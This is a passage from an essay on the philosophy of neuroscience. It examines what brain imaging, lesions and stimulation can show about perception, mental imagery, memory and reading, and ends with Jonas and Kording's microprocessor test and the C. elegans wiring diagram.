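*The Hermann grid illusion revisited* (Schiller and Carvey, 2005) gives two more objections to the retinal theory. Some changes to the grid should alter the difference in firing that the theory depends on, but people still see the spots. The receptive fields of ganglion cells are also not arranged as the theory assumes.

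The argument against Baumgartner is strong because it relies on Teller's identity family. People see spots in the straight grid and none in the wavy one, so their neural states must differ somewhere. A ganglion cell at a crossing should respond the same way to both grids, so its response alone can't make the crossing look dark. Other retinal cells presumably respond differently to the two grids, since everything a person sees passes through the retina. In the terms used for Uttal's argument, Baumgartner's theory is not even sufficient, because its mechanism would also produce spots in the wavy grid, where people see none.

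Schiller and Carvey propose instead that the spots come from cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. According to MIT's *The Neural Control of Vision*, a website from Schiller's laboratory, some of these cells respond to darkness along a vertical or horizontal strip. Some of them fire slightly in response to the dark squares even when the centres of their receptive fields lie on white, and this firing would make those white places look dark. Such cells respond best to straight lines, which may be why bending the lines affects the spots.

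This theory fits more of the facts, but it still needs a linking proposition. It assumes that when a cell of this type fires, the person sees darkness where the cell's receptive field is centred. The cortex is closer to the bridge locus than the retina is, so fewer later stages can interfere. The assumption may be true, but the match with the spots does not establish it.

### From seeing to thinking

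The Hermann grid illustrates why Uttal thought it was a false analogy to expect research on thought to match the success of research on the senses and movement. Researchers bent lines in the grid and asked people whether they still saw spots, and the results overturned an explanation that had lasted for decades.

They could do this partly because visual stimuli can be measured in physical units. Geier could state how much he had bent the lines, and Howe and Livingstone could state the brightness of their discs. Researchers can measure movements too, so if they decode the direction of a reach from the motor cortex, they can compare it with the arm's actual movement. But nobody can make a person's doubt about a job offer ten percent stronger and check what changes in her brain.

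Uttal's second difference is that signals in the sensory and motor systems travel mostly one way, from the eye inwards or from the brain to the muscles, so a researcher can follow a signal from stage to stage and see what each one does to it. In thinking, many regions presumably influence one another at once, so there may be no fixed order of stages to follow. This contrast is less sharp than Uttal needs, because vision, which is what Movshon's tangled web describes, also involves many signals from later areas back to earlier ones.

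A third difference is that people in many sensory experiments report only whether two things look the same or whether they can see anything at all. The physiologist Giles Brindley distinguished such "Class A" experiments from "Class B" experiments, in which people describe or compare sensations they can tell apart. Teller's safest inference uses a Class A report, since someone who can reliably distinguish two stimuli must have had different neural states. Two thoughts that differ must also involve different neural states, but an experimenter can't place two thoughts side by side and adjust one until they match.

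In *A Reply to Uttal (2004)*, Mobbs and Hall (2005) agreed with many of Uttal's warnings about fMRI, but blamed the problems on researchers who apply it to "more intangible cognitive phenomena" rather than on fMRI itself. They also thought Uttal was wrong to dismiss what imaging could contribute to the science of behaviour.

That reply concedes most of what Uttal said about thought, since reasoning and deciding are presumably among the intangible phenomena. But it divides phenomena by how well researchers can pin them down, rather than by whether they belong to the senses or to thought. Mental arithmetic is easier to pin down than doubt about a job offer, because arithmetic problems have right and wrong answers and an experimenter can make them harder by adding a digit. On this view, each mental ability needs its own assessment, and success with vision makes success more likely for abilities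 that resemble it closely enough.

Mental imagery is the obvious candidate for a resemblance between neural activity and experience. When someone pictures a candle, the experimenter has no candle to measure, but can tell the person what to picture and ask about its shape. The visual system also offers a guide to where in the brain to look.

### Pictures in the visual cortex

*On Picturing a Candle* (MacKisack, Aldworth and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea that the mind contains something like pictures back to Plato and Aristotle. Plato has Socrates speak of a painter in the soul, and Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image. Behaviourists later removed images from psychology, and behaviourism's founder, John Watson, reduced them to "motor habits in the larynx". Cognitive psychologists such as Allan Paivio, Roger Shepard and Stephen Kosslyn brought them back through their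 experiments.

Kosslyn became the best-known defender of the view that mental images are pictorial, and Pylyshyn its best-known critic. Anderson had argued that behaviour alone couldn't settle the dispute, but he allowed that "decisive physiological data" might. Brain scanners seemed likely to supply such data.

In a typical study, volunteers lie in the scanner, hear the names of objects and picture each one. MacKisack and colleagues describe the pattern that had emerged by 2016. Areas at the front and top of the brain help to create the image and keep it in mind. Areas in the temporal lobes, at the sides, hold information about what objects look like and send signals back towards the visual areas at the rear. This is roughly the reverse of what happens in seeing. As with arithmetic, the control condition matters. In one study, people pictured objects such as a candle, and the control was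 listening passively to abstract nouns. The difference in activity would therefore include the effort of doing a task and the difference in meaning between the words, as well as the image.

The argument that the brain contains pictures begins with the layout of the visual cortex. Cells that respond to neighbouring points in the scene mostly lie next to each other, so activity across the primary visual cortex forms a sort of map of what the eyes are looking at. If this map also becomes active when people imagine something, the pictorial theorist can propose that a mental image is a pattern of activity on the map.

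As it stands, this argument relies on resemblance. The cortical map is distorted and split between the two halves of the brain. Teller noted that vision scientists don't usually think they need to explain why people see an undistorted world despite the distortion. Nobody is looking at the map, so its shape doesn't have to match the shape of the experience. For the same reason, the map's likeness to a picture can't by itself explain why imagining a candle is like seeing one.

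A pictorial theorist can reply that the layout matters because of how the brain uses it. Suppose a clerk keeps exam papers in pigeonholes arranged like the seats in the exam hall. To find out who sat next to whom, she might use the arrangement and look in the neighbouring pigeonhole, or she might ignore it and consult a typed list. A photograph of the pigeonholes would serve as a seating plan in either case, so it wouldn't show which method she uses. Similarly, a scan could reveal a map-like pattern during imagery whether or not anything in the brain uses its spatial layout.

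This is a question about *format*, separate from whether the primary visual cortex is necessary for imagery and whether activity there is sufficient for an image. The main imagery experiments differ in which of these questions they address.

In *The Role of Area 17 in Visual Imagery*, Kosslyn and colleagues (1999) asked volunteers to close their eyes, picture sets of stripes and compare them, for example by length. A scan that tracks blood flow showed that the primary visual cortex (area 17) was active during the task. Because this correlation could not rule out that the activity was an unneeded by-product, the team also applied magnetic pulses over the region before people did the task. People then performed worse than after a sham treatment, both when they pictured the stripes and when they looked at real ones.

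The magnetic stimulation is evidence that the region, or something close to it, contributes to comparing imagined stripes. It doesn't show that the region is strictly necessary, because people could still do the task, though less well. It also provides little evidence about the format in which the region represents the stripes. If the region stored a coded list of their lengths, disrupting it would also make the comparisons harder.

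In *Vivid visual mental imagery in the absence of the primary visual cortex* (2012), Holly Bridge and colleagues described a man who was almost completely blind because of damage to the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He still had vivid mental images, and when he imagined things in the scanner, his brain activity looked like that of sighted people. When he was shown things, his brain responded much more weakly than theirs.

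One such case is enough to refute the claim that nobody can have a vivid image without an intact primary visual cortex. It doesn't contradict Kosslyn's result, because a region can help with a task that people can also manage without it. Comparing the lengths of stripes may also demand finer detail than picturing a familiar object, or the magnetic pulses may have affected neighbouring areas. The case makes it hard to hold that a pictorial image must be in the primary visual cortex, but it doesn't refute pictorial images, because the brain has several other maps of the visual scene and the man's images could have depended on those.

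In a meta-analysis of many scanning studies, *Visual mental imagery engages the left fusiform gyrus, but not the early visual cortex* (2021), Alfredo Spagna and colleagues found that imagery reliably coincided with activity in frontal and parietal areas and in a small region on the underside of the left temporal lobe. They found no evidence of imagery-related activity in the early visual cortex, which includes the primary visual cortex and adjacent areas. This fits the blind man's case well and counts against the older expectation that an image forms when signals from the temporal lobe reactivate the early visual areas.

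The finding is correlational, so it can't show that the left temporal region is necessary or sufficient. The lack of a rise in activity is also weak evidence that the early areas do nothing, because a region could change its pattern of activity without changing its average signal, and a meta-analysis of where activity rises would miss this. The result bears on the format of mental images only if one assumes that a pictorial image must appear as extra activity in the early areas.

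Pattern decoding can detect information in brain activity that averaging hides, even in people with *aphantasia*, who report having no visual images. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (*Current Biology*, 2025), Shuai Chang and colleagues scanned people with and without the condition while they tried to picture simple patterns. A classifier could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex which pattern someone was trying to picture, with about equal accuracy for both groups.

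If people with aphantasia are right about their own experience, the primary visual cortex can carry information about what someone is trying to imagine even when they have no image of it. In that case, the information is not sufficient for an image, and a theory that identifies the two is wrong. Someone could object that these people do have images but fail to notice or report them. It is hard to see how the scan could rule that out, because it can't reveal an image independently of what people say.

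Chang's other findings give the pictorial theorist a better reply. A classifier trained on scans of people seeing the patterns could also recognise which pattern someone was imagining if they had ordinary imagery, but not if they had aphantasia. Each half of the brain normally handles the opposite side of the visual scene, but in the aphantasia group the information was on the same side as the imagined pattern. So the activity in these people seems not to have been a weaker copy of what happens in seeing. A pictorial theorist can say that people with aphantasia have the information in some other format, and that an image occurs only when activity in the visual cortex resembles the activity in seeing.

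That would explain the difference between the groups, and it is the closest any of these results comes to the question of format. But a propositional theorist can accept all of it. She can say that the classifier transfers between seeing and ordinary imagining because they share a code, and still deny that the code is pictorial. The classifier only learned which patterns of activity go with which labels. Like the photograph of the pigeonholes, it can't show whether the brain uses the spatial layout. To find that out, a researcher would have to alter the layout and see whether the person's answers change to match.

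## What do lesions and stimulation add to correlation?

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. Long before brain scanners existed, neurologists learned about the brain from interventions and from accidental injuries that could be studied in the same way. Siddiqi and colleagues (2022) trace the early maps of brain function to patients such as Phineas Gage, who survived an iron rod passing through his skull, and H.M., who could no longer form lasting memories after an operation for epilepsy. They also mention the surgeon Wilder Penfield, who applied electric current to his patients' brains. Such studies became less common once imaging allowed researchers to map healthy brains.

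Many neuroscientists say that imaging shows that a region is involved in a task, while lesions (areas of damage) show that it is necessary. Fellows (2012), in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*, says nearly the same about lesions. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* adds that some researchers call the weakness of imaging its "causality gap". This summary slightly understates what imaging can show, and most lesion studies can't fully support its claim about necessity.

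### What an imaging experiment changes

Weber and Thompson-Schill (2010), in *Functional Neuroimaging Can Support Causal Claims about Brain Function*, object to calling imaging merely correlational, because an imaging researcher manipulates the stimulus or the task. If she shows people frightened faces at times she has chosen, and activity in the amygdala rises each time, then the faces caused the rise. She can't draw the same kind of causal conclusion when she compares brain activity with people's ages or reaction times, because she set neither.

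Psychologists usually want to know how brain activity influences behaviour. Weber and Thompson-Schill borrow a framework in which lesions and stimulation provide evidence about P(*B* | *A*), the probability of a behaviour *B* given brain activity *A*, while imaging provides evidence about P(*A* | *B*). Bayes's theorem, which Poldrack used to assess reverse inference, connects the two. If everything else stays the same, P(*B* | *A*) rises with P(*A* | *B*).

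The theorem alone can't show that one thing causes another. Suppose the clerk hums whenever she sorts papers and at no other time. Both probabilities are then 1, but persuading her to hum would not get any papers sorted. A stimulation experiment measures how often a behaviour follows when somebody *makes* the activity happen, which can be completely different from how often the two occur together when we only watch.

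Imaging can still provide evidence about causes if researchers have reason to think that regions active during a task often contribute to it. Suppose that 10% of regions contribute to some task, and that a scan finds activity in 80% of those regions and in 20% of the others. The probability that an active region contributes is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, which is roughly three times the starting figure but still below 50%. Researchers rely on this kind of reasoning when they use a scan to decide where to apply magnetic stimulation. Weber and Thompson-Schill point out that this practice would make no sense if imaging provided no information about causes. They claim only that imaging provides "causal information, although not causal certainty", and they concede that lesions and stimulation are more powerful once researchers know where to stimulate or which patients to test.

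Moore's sealed boxes help show what intervention adds to observation. Machine C's lamp alternates exactly like machine A's, but C has four states, and the engineer's second lamp, which lights in the third and fourth states, reveals them. Suppose a relay inside the box controls that second lamp. Nobody can tell by watching whether the relay also affects the first lamp. But if the experimenter flips the relay, she moves C from its first state to its third, and the first lamp keeps alternating as before, so the relay makes no difference to that lamp. If she moves machine B from its first state to its third in the same way, its lamp, which normally runs off, on, off, off, will stay dark at the next press when it should have come on.

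### A patient who managed without

*Delineating Necessary and Sufficient Neural Systems with Functional Imaging Studies* (Price, Mummery and Moore, 1999) combines imaging with evidence from lesions to identify the regions a task requires. A region is *necessary* if the task fails without it. A region or set of regions is *sufficient* if it can support the task without the others.

When healthy volunteers judged whether things were similar in meaning, parts of their left temporal, parietal and inferior frontal cortex were more active than when they judged physical size. The inferior frontal activity appeared in every volunteer, so someone with only the scans might well have expected it to be essential. But patients studied earlier who had damage there could still do the task, while patients with temporal and parietal damage had trouble with meaning.

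Price and colleagues saw three possible explanations. The obvious one is that the inferior frontal region isn't necessary. Alternatively, the matching region in the right hemisphere might have taken over its work, or surviving tissue around the damage might still have been doing it. Behavioural tests can't rule out either alternative, so they scanned a patient.

The patient, SW, had extensive damage to the left frontal, inferior parietal and superior temporal cortex, but could still match words and pictures by meaning. The scans showed activity in surviving temporal tissue near the damage, but none in the inferior frontal region on either side. Price and colleagues concluded that the remaining temporal and parietal areas and an area in the upper middle part of the frontal lobe were sufficient for the task, and that the inferior frontal activity in the healthy volunteers was not necessary.

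This result shows that both halves of the slogan need correcting. The lesion evidence was ambiguous until a scan resolved it, and the scans of healthy people had picked out a region that at least one person could do without. The conclusion depends on a scan finding no activity, which is weaker evidence than finding some, since activity can be too faint or too variable to detect. SW's surviving regions were also "sufficient" only in a loose sense, because they performed the task inside a living brain with working eyes, and nobody supposes that they could have done it alone.

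### Two routes to the same result

Price and colleagues hoped their method would eventually identify the necessary and sufficient regions for any task. Twelve years later, in *Modules and brain mapping*, Friston and Price (2011) called that ambition "misguided". It did not account for *degeneracy*, the ability of different structures to perform the same function. If two regions can each support a task, neither is necessary, and some tasks may have no necessary region.

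Suppose the clerk's office has a window as well as a desk lamp, and either gives enough light to read by. During the day, an observer sees light coming from both while she works. She keeps working if he breaks the lamp, or if he mends it and then covers the window. She stops only if he removes both sources of light at once, so if he tests them one at a time, he might wrongly conclude that she doesn't need light.

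The table compares this arrangement with one in which a task needs both of two brain regions.

| Damage | If the task needs both regions | If either region is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| First region only | Fails | Succeeds |
| Second region only | Fails | Succeeds |
| Both regions | Fails | Fails |

In healthy people, both regions may be active under either arrangement, so a scan doesn't distinguish the two arrangements. Studying patients with damage to one region doesn't reveal degeneracy either, because they perform normally, which makes the region look irrelevant. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, therefore recommended alternating between scans of healthy people, studies of patients' deficits and scans of patients.

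The two arrangements would also produce different proportions of patients with a deficit. If each region is damaged independently in a proportion *p* of patients, 1 − (1 − *p*)² of them will fail a task that needs both regions, while *p*² will fail a task that either region can support alone. With *p* at 20%, these are 36% and 4%. Real strokes follow the blood vessels and tend to damage neighbouring regions together, so the actual figures won't match these exactly.

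Friston and Price describe three patients who seem to fit the second arrangement. One had damage to the left parietal cortex and to the left insula and putamen, which lie deeper in the brain, and had impaired reading. The other two each had damage to only one of these regions and read normally. Friston and Price infer that reading can rely on either the parietal cortex or the putamen and insula. Three patients is a small sample, and the impaired patient had lost more tissue, which alone might explain the impairment. But a study of healthy people reading familiar words aloud provides independent support, since those with more activity in the putamen tended to have less in the parietal cortex.

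That last finding suggests that different people may use different routes. *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) distinguishes this possibility from one in which a single brain contains both routes, with the second either active alongside the first or dormant. Averaging across people can hide the difference. If six of ten volunteers read by one route and four by the other, the group's brain map will show activity in both, just as it would if everyone used both.

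Differences between people also complicate the study of lesions. Price (2018), in *The evolution of cognitive models*, shows scans of two patients with damage to the left angular gyrus, part of the parietal lobe. One had difficulty reading and writing. The other had a slightly larger lesion but could read without trouble. They may have used different routes for reading before their injuries, but they may also have differed in how much they had read, or in what else was wrong with them.

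*Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of lifting a cup to distinguish degeneracy from redundancy. Being able to use either hand is degeneracy, which is useful if one hand gets hurt. Using both hands when one would do is redundancy, which wastes effort. A scan that shows activity in two regions, each sufficient for the task, may be detecting redundancy, but it takes damage to reveal degeneracy.

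Most experiments aren't designed to find effects that depend on damage to several regions at once. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* reports that lesion research, old and new, has mainly disturbed one element at a time. Twenty regions form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of any size. Researchers who work with patients can study only the combinations that strokes and accidents happen to damage.

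### The face area

The fusiform face area is a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Evidence for its role in seeing faces came first from correlational studies, then from lesions and electrical stimulation.

A face differs from a house in many ways, so a stronger brain response to faces might only reflect something about the pictures. To avoid this problem, researchers show a face to one eye and a house to the other. The viewer sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, although the pictures never change. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* (Mckilliam, 2024) reviews evidence that activity in the face area rises when the person experiences the face. The activity therefore follows the experience and not just the picture, but it might still be a by-product.

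Lesions make that less likely, since damage to the area can impair people's experience of faces while sparing many of their other perceptual abilities. Stimulation provides stronger evidence because the experimenter chooses where and when it happens. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues worked with a patient who had electrodes on the surface of his brain for medical reasons. When they passed current through two sites that responded selectively to faces, the real faces he was looking at became distorted. Neither sham stimulation, which used no current, nor stimulation elsewhere affected the faces.

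In a 2017 study, Gerwin Schalk and colleagues electrically stimulated a patient's face area while he looked at an object, and he reported an illusory face on top of it. When they stimulated a nearby site that responded to colour, he saw rainbows instead. In both cases the object itself looked the same as before. Classifiers can often extract information about objects other than faces from activity in the face area. If the patient's perception of objects depended on that information, we would expect stimulation to change how the object looked. The result therefore supports Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein's warning that the brain may not use all the information a decoder can read.

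That evidence comes from two patients, who described what they saw in their own words. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports broader testing, with stimulation at 52 sites in the fusiform region, 24 of them face-selective. The patients looked at a real face and said whether it changed. They reported distortions only during real stimulation, and only at some of the face-selective sites. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal because clinical time and equipment didn't allow for a properly controlled experiment.

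Even if we accept the stimulation results, they don't show that activity in the face area is sufficient for seeing a face. Mckilliam repeats a point made by the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher that nobody thinks a face area kept active in a Petri dish would experience faces. The brain can also represent a face without the person being conscious of it, so conscious perception must require something besides activity in this area. Mckilliam prefers to ask what difference a region makes, and compares the ways one can affect a radio. Cutting off the mains turns off the radio, but also the fridge and the lights. The on/off switch affects only the radio, and the volume knob finely adjusts its loudness.

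The face area is much more like the radio's controls than like the mains. The primary visual cortex is closer to the mains for many tasks. Weber and Thompson-Schill note that magnetic pulses there would impair performance on tests of attention, memory and language, because people have to see the test materials. If a lesion study of memory happened to include this region, the results would show that it is necessary but reveal nothing about memory.

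Researchers who can't implant electrodes can pass weak currents through the scalp. *Effects of transcranial electrical stimulation on face identification and related perceptual processes*, a 2026 review, brings together 28 such studies. Some measured whether people could tell who someone was, while others measured abilities such as judging a face's orientation. The outcomes varied so much that the review discusses them in separate groups. Uttal's complaint about ill-defined mental terms applies here as well, because a researcher who can change "face processing" still has to define it.

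### Uttal's four criteria

Uttal didn't deny that interventions could provide stronger evidence than imaging. He borrowed four criteria from a review of memory research by Stephen Martin, Paul Grimwood and Richard Morris (2000), who were assessing the hypothesis that the brain stores memories by changing the strength of *synapses*, the connections between neurons. Put simply, the criteria are:

1. *Detectability*. If an animal remembers something, its synapses should have changed somewhere, and the change should be detectable.
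2. *Anterograde alteration*. Preventing the change while the animal is learning should impair the memory.
3. *Retrograde alteration*. Altering the synapses after the animal has learned should alter the memory.
4. *Mimicry*. Producing the same pattern of changes artificially should give the animal an apparent memory of something that never happened.

Correlational evidence can satisfy only the first criterion. The second and third require the experimenter to remove something, much as a lesion does, and the fourth, mimicry, requires her to add something. Mimicry is the hardest because she has to know which pattern of changes makes up a particular memory.

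Experiments on animals had met the second criterion, at least in part, long before Uttal wrote. In 1986, Morris and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocks one way of strengthening synapses, and the rats were worse at learning where to find a platform hidden under water. Experiments could meet the third only after the development of *optogenetics*, in which researchers make neurons produce a light-sensitive protein so that a flash of light can switch them on. In 2014, Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues trained rats to fear the stimulation of a set of inputs to the amygdala. A pattern of light pulses known to weaken synapses then removed the fear, and a pattern known to strengthen them brought it back.

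The experiments that came closest to mimicry were on the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues (2012) engineered mice so that the neurons active while a mouse learned to fear a chamber would become sensitive to light. They later put the mouse in a different chamber, where it had no reason to be afraid, and shone light on those neurons. The mouse froze, as frightened mice do. Mice that hadn't learned to fear anything didn't freeze when given the same treatment, so the light itself wasn't frightening.

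This experiment reactivated a memory the mouse already had, but in 2013 Ramirez, Liu and colleagues created a false one. They tagged the neurons that were active while a mouse explored a harmless chamber, then reactivated them with light while shocking the mouse in a different chamber. When the mouse returned to the first chamber, it froze, although it had never been shocked there. It didn't freeze in a chamber unconnected with either event. The method created a false memory when the team tagged neurons in the dentate gyrus, one part of the hippocampus, but not when they tagged neurons in another part.

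In 2019, Gisella Vetere and colleagues stimulated the part of a mouse's smell system that responds to one odour, and at the same time stimulated pathways that signal something good or bad. The mice later sought out or avoided the real odour, although they had never smelled it before. This result answers a possible objection to the earlier experiment, that it had only joined two experiences the mouse had really had, visiting the first chamber and receiving shocks.

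These results meet much of what Uttal demands, and two of them were published before his 2014 article. But Martin, Grimwood and Morris were testing a hypothesis about synapses. Liu and Ramirez activated whole cells without directly manipulating the synapses, so they reproduced a pattern of activity rather than a pattern of synaptic change. Uttal could also object that freezing in a mouse is very different from reasoning. These experiments don't refute his fourth premise, that success with simpler functions doesn't carry over to thought, although they do extend that success from sensation to memory.

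### Switching on chosen neurons

Liu and Ramirez controlled neurons as a group, selected by when they had been active. Uttal believed that cognition depends on which individual neurons fire, and in 2014 he thought control at that level was out of reach. Researchers soon gained that control in living mice. They use a hologram to split a laser beam into many small spots and aim each at a chosen cell, while a microscope records how the cells around it respond.

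James Marshel and colleagues (2019) used this method in the visual cortex of mice that had learned to tell apart stripes of two orientations. The team directly stimulated small sets of neurons that responded to one of the orientations, and the mice made the correct response for that orientation. When the team stimulated more than a critical number of these neurons, many others that responded to the same orientation also became active, and the activity resembled the response to real stripes.

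Nick Robinson and colleagues (2020) stimulated *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Their mice ran along a virtual track and licked for a reward at one point on it. Stimulating a few of the place cells for that point made the mice more likely to lick elsewhere, as though they had reached it.

These experiments show that Uttal was too pessimistic about what researchers would be able to do, but Marshel's results support his claim that pooled signals leave out what matters. Neurons that respond most strongly to different orientations lie close together in the mouse's visual cortex, so stimulating one set or the other could produce much the same total activity in a voxel. The mouse's response depended on which cells were active, so in this case at least, the pooled signal could miss what determined the behavior.

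This result does little to weaken the complexity premise. The researchers controlled a small number of cells out of many millions, and chose them because earlier recordings had shown what they responded to. Nobody has a comparable list of cells for a moral judgment. The method also requires altering genes and opening the skull, so it can't be used in ordinary studies of people.

### Effects at a distance

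An intervention in one brain area can disturb another, which can make the first area seem necessary for a behavior when it isn't. Timothy Otchy and colleagues (2015) found that temporarily silencing the motor cortex of rats disrupted a skilled movement they had learned. But after permanent damage to the same area, the rats recovered the skill without further training.

They found the same contradiction in songbirds and worked out the reason. Silencing a region called Nif disrupted a bird's song, but birds whose Nif they had destroyed could sing again within days. Nif sends signals to a second region that controls song, and suddenly silencing Nif disrupts that region's activity. If Nif stays silent permanently, the second region's activity recovers, and it can control song without Nif.

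Stimulation has the same problem. In a single patient described in *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, current applied to any one of four face-selective regions reduced the response to faces in distant ones, some in the other half of the brain. So when current in the fusiform gyrus distorts how a face looks to a patient, the distortion may depend partly on effects elsewhere in the brain. Magnetic stimulation from outside the head, like the pulses in Kosslyn's imagery study, is even harder to confine to one region. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* warns that the pulses may change someone's performance by means other than their effect on the targeted area. It suggests scanning people to see where the effects spread and using more than one control condition.

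After a permanent lesion, these region-to-region effects have had time to settle, but the brain has also had time to reorganise. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (Seghier and Price, 2023) quotes Paul Grobstein, who reversed the slogan because of such problems. He held that a lesion study can show that a circuit is sufficient for some behaviour, but not that it is necessary. If an ability survives, the remaining brain must be sufficient for it. If the ability is lost, the damage may have disabled a distant circuit that could otherwise have supported it.

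Seghier and Price think he goes slightly too far. Lesion studies can establish necessity where the effects of damage don't change over time or differ between people. But such cases are uncommon, and the lesions that cause lasting problems are often so large that it is hard to say which part matters. In their framework, a region is necessary only if every patient with the symptom has damage there, so one exception rules it out. They would rather call a region "critical", meaning only that damage to it will affect some function and may cause symptoms at some point. This term also avoids the question of whether a region was ever necessary if the lost ability returns after a few months because surviving tissue has adapted.

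### From a region to a theory

Lesions can still help test theories. Some psychologists have proposed that people recognise speech with the help of the system they use to produce it. *Effect of Bilateral Opercular Syndrome on Speech Perception* reports on patients with damage to the motor speech system on both sides of the brain. Their own speech was extremely impaired, but they could recognise other people's speech almost normally. Brain reorganisation in the long time since surgery might explain this, but it had not restored their ability to speak, which makes that explanation less convincing. The result is therefore strong evidence against a theory on which listeners need the motor system. It is still possible that the motor system normally helps, because hearing alone may be a second route that is sufficient for recognition.

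Lesions are much less useful for picking out the one correct theory among those that remain. Reading is the clearest example, and Price tells its history. Some patients with brain damage have more trouble reading irregular words such as "yacht" than invented ones such as "shup", and others have the opposite trouble. In 1973, John Marshall and Freda Newcombe explained this by proposing two reading routes. One recognises whole words, which is the only way to get "yacht" right, and the other works out sounds from letters, which is the only way to read "shup". On their account, each group of patients had lost one route and kept the other.

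The pattern strongly suggests that there are two such routes, but it doesn't prove it. In the 1990s, David Plaut and colleagues built a computer model with no separate routes for whole words and for letters. One pathway goes directly from spelling to sound and handles both kinds of word, and another goes through meaning. Damaging different parts of the model produces the same two kinds of trouble. Both theories are therefore sufficient to explain the pattern, and we can't use the patients who inspired the first theory to choose between them.

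*From Action to Cognition* observes that this style of research was never mainly about location. Neuropsychologists used patients to divide abilities into component processes, and many paid little attention to where the damage was. Knowing the precise location would not have settled the dispute about reading, because each theory describes the steps between seeing a word and saying it, and neither specifies where in the cortex those steps happen. Even if surgeons proved that people cannot read "yacht" without a certain square centimetre of the temporal lobe, a supporter of either theory could add that area to her diagram and keep her theory.

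## When does a description of a system become an explanation?

Nobody knows for certain how people read "yacht", so researchers who study the brain areas involved can't check how close their findings are to the right explanation. But they could test their methods on a machine that engineers already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console.

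### A chip with a known explanation

The 6502 fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and goes on to the next. To add two numbers, it sends them from its registers, which are small stores of data, to an arithmetic circuit. That circuit is built from adders, the adders from logic gates, and the gates from transistors, which are electrical switches. Engineering students routinely learn this hierarchy.

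Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip that another team had built from microscope images. They could record all 3,510 transistors and change any of them, which is far better access than anyone has to a brain. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

To imitate brain damage, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while damaging any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) The transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, and none is specialised for a game, but researchers who found the same pattern in a brain might well conclude that it had cells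 specialised for Donkey Kong.

Neuroscientists also plot a neuron's firing rate against some feature of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to brightness, much like the line detectors that Teller criticised. The five transistors that Jonas and Kording show as examples had no direct role in setting the brightness.

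Jonas and Kording found almost no correlation between pairs of transistors, but the assumption that transistors worked independently failed badly when they looked at 64 together. An adder shows how this can happen. When it adds two binary digits, the sum digit is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are random, the sum digit is uncorrelated with either one, so checking only pairs would miss the addition even though the two inputs together completely determine the sum digit.

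They also averaged the switching over patches of the chip, roughly as fMRI pools neurons. The patches had distinct rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. They then applied *Granger causality* to the averages, testing whether past activity in one patch helped to predict later activity in another. This method correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

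A final analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed the switch between reading from memory and writing to it. Both are real features of the chip, but knowing about them does not explain how it adds numbers.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept that comparing the 6502 with the brain calls for caution, because a small team designed the chip in a few years, whereas the brain evolved. But they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, compared with the brain's hundreds of types of neuron, and it does exactly the same thing every time, while neurons are noisy.

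In one respect, though, the chip is harder to study than the brain. It can run any program, and Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall in its program, which is stored in memory outside the processor. The processor has no part devoted to one game, so damaging it could not reveal one. Some parts of the brain, such as the fusiform face area, do seem to be specialised, so brain lesions may be more informative.

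The choice of experiments also matters. Jonas and Kording simulated only ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing. They agree that the lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had been repeating one operation, such as addition, and say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. Coltheart's critics had made a similar point, that imaging is most useful to a researcher who already has theories to compare.

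So the study is weak evidence about how hard the brain will be to understand, but it is a good counterexample to the idea that standard analyses will produce an explanation if given enough data. Uttal blamed the lack of a theory partly on pooled signals, but here the analyses failed to produce an explanation even though the researchers had data on every transistor.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

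Biologists have mapped the connections among all 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and can switch on chosen neurons with light. Eronen and Bringmann acknowledge in *On worms, mirror neurons and explaining human behavior* that this work has had some success, such as identifying groups of neurons associated with moving forwards and backwards. But nobody can reliably predict the worm's behaviour from its nervous system, and models based on video recordings of its movements predict it better.

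One reason is that the wiring diagram leaves out the chemicals that some neurons release to change how others respond. A neuron called AIA can be active when the worm is moving forwards or when it is staying in one place, depending on whether the worm can smell food. The connections are the same in both cases, so the diagram can't show which role AIA is playing.

Eronen and Bringmann conclude that explanations of human behaviour should not start with neurons. They want psychologists to look first for stable patterns in behaviour, much as Uttal did. A typical brain-imaging voxel contains more than 300 times as many neurons as the entire worm C. elegans.

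Their case against relying on wiring alone is strong, but their case against neuroscience in general is weaker. Biologists discovered the chemical signals by studying the nervous system, and those signals help explain why AIA changes its role. The video models predict the worm's movements better, but they contain no account of what makes it move. To decide whether that matters, we need a clearer idea of what an explanation is.

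### Marr's three levels

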